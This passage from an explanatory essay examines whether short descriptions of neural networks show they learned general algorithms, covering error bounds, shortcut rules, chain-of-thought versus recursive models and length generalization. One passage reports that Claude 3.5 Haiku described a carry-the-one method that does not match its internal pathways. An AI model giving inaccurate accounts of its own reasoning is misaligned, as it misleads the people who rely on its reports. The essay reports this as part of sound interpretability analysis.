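3. In a language of this kind, the values of 2^(−L) for all possible rules add up to at most 1. The chance that any rule fits the inputs while exceeding its bound is therefore at most d.

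For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 inputs and d = 0.01, the numerator is 693 + 4.6, or about 698, so the error rate is at most 0.7%. Increasing the confidence by lowering d to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.71%. The length of the rule affects the bound much more. The 2,838 bits of column addition give a bound of 2.0%, and the 160,000 bits we estimated for Llama3-8B's heuristics give a bound above 100%, which doesn't limit the error rate at all.

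A more expressive language hardly weakens the bound. For example, a language that can express a million times as many rules, but makes each description 20 bits longer, raises the bound for our 1,000-bit rule from 0.70% to 0.71%.

However, the bound holds only for new inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. If the training pairs all have numbers below 1,000, a quus with a limit of 1,000 makes no errors on that distribution, so it satisfies the bound. But it gets nearly every answer wrong on random pairs below a million. A different group, also Yang and colleagues, found correlations between prequential regret and errors on new images. The same restriction applies to these correlations, because the training and test images came from the same collections.

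The guarantee can also miss rare inputs within the training range. Of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000, only nine have both numbers below 3. There is a 41% chance that 100,000 random pairs include none of these nine, and a rule could then get them all wrong without affecting the bound.

### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

In the recursive-model study, a shortcut is a rule that matches the intended rule on all the training inputs but has a shorter description. When a shortcut exists, a learner that always chooses the shortest rule that fits will never choose the intended one.

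One example is the task of checking whether a string consists of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Among the 31 strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else is correct on all 31, and it may be shorter than instructions for comparing the two blocks. But the rule wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies.

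Widening the range to strings of up to 100 symbols lengthens the list to 50 entries and 2,550 symbols, while the intended rule stays the same length. A growth curve would therefore distinguish this shortcut from the intended rule.

The mistake in the second example is harder to catch. Each input is a network of points joined by lines, with two of the points marked. The intended rule accepts a network if it is a single ring with the marked points exactly opposite each other. Every training example that fails the rule is a pair of separate rings with one marked point on each. Checking only whether the marked points are connected therefore gives the right answer for all the training examples. The description of this check stays the same length even for rings of a thousand points, so the growth curve is flat. To reveal the mistake, a tester has to include a new kind of input, such as a ring whose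 marked points are next to each other.

Increasing a range parameter exposes only rules that fail as it rises. Before accepting a flat curve as evidence of a general algorithm, the tester should also vary any other features that correlated with the right answer in training.

### Chain-of-thought and recursive models

Yang and colleagues studied the extent to which a model's surroundings can provide shortcuts. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes its intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model instead solves each subproblem in a separate text, using the same weights, and passes back only the answer.

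The models evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7. When a recursive model computes the square, its context contains only that subproblem, while a chain-of-thought model's context also contains the outer expression and any earlier steps. Both kinds of model learn from the same calculations and predict the same next symbols, so the comparison changes only the context.

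The theory predicts little difference between the chain-of-thought transformer and the recursive model on new expressions drawn from the same distribution as the training expressions. The transformer can reconstruct what the recursive model would see and apply the same rule, using a fixed number of extra layers and a number of weights that is larger by a constant factor. Its description also grows by at most a constant factor plus a fixed amount. If the description doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 bits, the error bound in our example would rise from 0.7% to 1.4%.

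The paper proves that a rule that achieves a certain saving in length must fail on at least one other input. Let v(x) be the part of a complete text x that the recursive model sees, and suppose that v(x) is enough to determine the right next symbol. If a chain-of-thought rule fits all the training texts and is strictly shorter than the shortest rule that fits them using v(x) alone, then for at least one training text x, the chain-of-thought rule gives the right answer when it reads x but a wrong answer when it reads only v(x).

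The proof assumes the opposite, that the chain-of-thought rule always gives the same answer for x and v(x). The rule would then still fit the training data if it read only v(x), so it would be one of the rules that use only the visible part. The shortest of those rules could therefore be no longer than the chain-of-thought rule, which contradicts the premise that it is longer.

The model fails on a subproblem that it has already solved correctly inside a longer text. If the training data also include every subproblem on its own, a rule that depends on the surrounding text cannot save length this way. The learner might still choose such a rule for other reasons, for example because it is exactly as short as a rule that ignores the surrounding text.

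### Results beyond the training range

The experiments used six-layer transformers with about 10.65 million weights. The recursive models needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy on new expressions of the same kind, but the chain-of-thought models caught up with enough data.

The results were very different for longer calculations. Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on calculations of up to 595 symbols, counting intermediate steps, then tested them on longer ones.

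| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive (% correct) | Chain of thought (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| More than 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

At twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model was about as accurate as guessing one digit out of ten. The recursive model's accuracy also fell eventually, partly because some of its separate texts became longer than any it had seen in training. Excluding expressions with these longer texts raised its accuracy in the last row from 76.4% to 85.0%, so the longer texts explain only part of the decline. The model is proven to be protected against changes in a subproblem's surroundings only if it met that subproblem in training.

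Failure on long calculations doesn't establish that the model used a shortcut. To test for shortcuts directly, the researchers added six signals that always agreed with the answer in training, then broke that correlation.

In one case, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a smaller expression with the value z. In training, Y always has the value that makes the final answer equal z. If z is 7, squaring twice gives 9 and then 1, so Y is 6 and the answer is 7. A chain-of-thought model can copy the 7 from earlier in the text. For the final addition, the recursive model receives only the 1 from the squaring, which is the same whether z was 1, 3, 7 or 9. In the test, Y varies freely. If z is 7 and Y is 2, the right answer is 3, but a model that copies z still outputs 7.

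| Planted signal | Recursive (% correct) | Chain of thought (% correct) | Chain-of-thought answers that match the signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| A number in a hidden intermediate step | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions at which a result is 0 | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
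| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

Each row's figures come from 300 test expressions, and the sums keep only their last digit. Before the connection was broken, the chain-of-thought models scored at least 99.7% in every case, which is strong evidence that they had learned the planted signals. But Yang and colleagues did not measure the length of what the networks had learned, so the results do not confirm that the learned rules took fewer bits than the intended ones.

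The copying case is another reason to check explanations against activations as well as outputs. The explanations "it evaluates the expression" and "it copies z" both predict every training answer, and both stay short as Z gets longer.

### Heuristics compress too

An explanation only has to capture some regularity to be shorter than a lookup table. Suppose an adding network is explained as rounding both numbers to the nearest ten and adding the results. This gives the exact sum for only 9% of pairs. But the error is never more than 10, and correcting it takes an average of about 4 bits per pair, compared with 11 bits for an entry in the plain table. At N = 1,000, the explanation and its corrections take about 4 million bits, compared with 11 million for the table.

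A saving of 7 million bits cannot plausibly be luck, even though the rule rarely gives the right answer. The growth curve shows that this rule is not a general algorithm, because the corrections increase in proportion to the number of pairs. A larger collection of heuristics needs fewer corrections and is harder to distinguish from an algorithm. One rule about sums from 150 to 180 applies to 5,146 ordered pairs, so a 50-bit description of it uses only about 0.01 bits per pair.

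### General procedures with long descriptions

A long description can also lead a tester to reject a general procedure. He and Wu's controller has 256 units, and in the standard design the connections among them alone have 196,608 weights, which take up about 6.3 million bits. But the procedure for reversing a string has only eight cases, determined by whether the machine is reading input or writing output, which input symbol it receives, and which symbol it finds in memory. Once the memory's operations are defined, a few dozen bits could specify what to do in each case.

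These machines were trained on strings of at most five symbols, but with a larger memory attached afterward, every one reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A lookup table for reversing strings of n bits takes n × 2ⁿ bits, which is shorter than the list of a machine's connections until n reaches 19. A tester who compared the two at n = 10 would wrongly conclude that the machine was no better than a table.

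Random faults also lengthen the description, as in our earlier example of a network that departs from column addition on one pair in a hundred. Reporting the rule and the residual separately shows that the rule hasn't changed.

Some tasks have no general rule to find. Matching 200 countries with their capitals, given both lists, takes about 1,245 bits if every pairing is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect a network that has learned them all to use fewer. English past tenses combine a rule, which adds "-ed", with a list of irregular verbs, and a network that stores that list has not failed to generalize. A tester should therefore compare the explanation with the shortest known procedure for the task as well as with the lookup table.

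### Tables inside algorithms

Even column addition contains a lookup table of the hundred one-digit sums. The procedure is still general because it uses the same table for every column, however long the numbers are.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, combines a table of this kind with rough estimates. For 36 + 59, one pathway in the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the last digit with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. The rough estimate only needs to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, because only one of them ends in 5, in this case 95.

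The last-digit feature also works outside plain arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995. When researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored entry used both in arithmetic and in predicting a date looks much more like part of a general procedure than like a memorized answer to 36 + 59.

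The rough pathway might not extend to larger numbers as well as the last-digit pathway. If it needed a separate feature for every pair of ranges, each ten numbers wide, it would need 100 features for numbers below 100 and 10,000 for numbers below 1,000, while the table of last digits would still have 100 entries. The feature count is hypothetical, but it shows that a tester should measure the two pathways separately, because a single total wouldn't show that one is general and the other isn't.

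A model's own account of its method can be short and general without matching its internal pathways. When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which does not match the pathways inside the model.

### Why a short explanation is still evidence

The best defense of the test is that there are few short procedures, so one is unlikely to fit by chance. Suppose a tester writes down the 2,831-bit procedure for N = 100, then tries it on 1,000 random pairs from the wider range up to N = 1,000. Each new sum has 1,999 possible values. If the network's answers were random, the chance that the procedure would match all of them would be about 2^(−10,965). Even if the tester saw the answers first and searched every procedure of up to 2,831 bits, the chance of finding one that matched would be below 2^(−8,000).

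If the tester fixed the explanation before the new test, they can estimate its error without considering its length. If it matches 1,000 random pairs, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on less than 0.5% of the wider range. Its short length gives further assurance that it could not have already contained the new answers, because a thousand arbitrary sums would take about 10,965 bits, nearly four times the length of the whole procedure.

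It is harder to establish whether the rule continues beyond every range the tester has tried. For this, the defense must also assume that shorter rules are more likely to be the ones the network follows. Suppose we give each rule a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. In the simple code for whole numbers, stating a limit M takes about 2 log₂ M + 1 bits, so a quus that matches addition only up to M has at most about 1/(2M²) of addition's weight. All the versions with limits above N together have about 1/(2N) of addition's weight, which is 0.5% at N = 100 and 0.05% at N = 1,000. On this assumption, a quus becomes steadily less likely as the tester widens the range.

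Some limits may be more likely than others in real networks. In the Llama3 models, for example, a rule that changes at 1,000 needs only the condition "if a number takes more than one token", so that limit should get far more weight than its size alone would justify. Training also makes some rules more likely than others, and given Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, we cannot assume that it finds the shortest one.

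### How wide the range has to be

The range of string lengths a learner must see to find a rule that also works on longer strings depends on which kinds of rule are possible, even if the learner always finds the shortest rule. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies a learner that sees the right answer for every string up to some length and returns the simplest rule that fits them all.

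A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of states. If the right automaton has c states, its outputs on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish it from any other automaton with no more than c states, because the two must disagree on at least one of those strings. Parity needs two states, one for odd and one for even, so the seven strings of up to two symbols, including the empty one, are enough to determine it among automata with at most two states.

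Context-free grammars can describe patterns such as nested brackets or equal blocks of 0s and 1s. For grammars up to any given size, there is a length such that two grammars that agree on all strings up to that length also agree on all longer strings. But no program can calculate such a length from the size of the grammars. If one could, we could tell whether any two grammars produce the same strings by checking every string up to that length, and no program can do this for all grammars.

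Chen and colleagues also studied C-RASP, a programming language that covers what transformers of limited precision can compute. For a class of one-layer programs, the sufficient length grows no faster than the square of the precision. For a class of two-layer programs, the bound is a power of the precision, and the exponent increases with the number of attention heads.

These results make the defense precise, but they are hard to apply to a trained network. A recurrent network whose state is a single 32-bit number could have about 4.3 billion states. To test it as a finite automaton, a tester would have to run it on every string of up to 8.6 billion symbols. For a practical guarantee, the tester has to show that the network uses far fewer states, which requires looking at its mechanism.

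He and Wu offer a way to do part of this with short inputs. They gave some controllers an extra input that counted the steps so far, then changed the count without changing the string. This changed at most 0.05% of the answers on reversal, duplication and a stack task, and the machines for those tasks were still exact on 500-symbol strings. On modular arithmetic, giving short strings the step counts of 500-symbol ones changed between 33% and 55% of the answers. The modular arithmetic machines had also fit their training data, but their accuracy fell to between 29% and 67% on 500-symbol strings.
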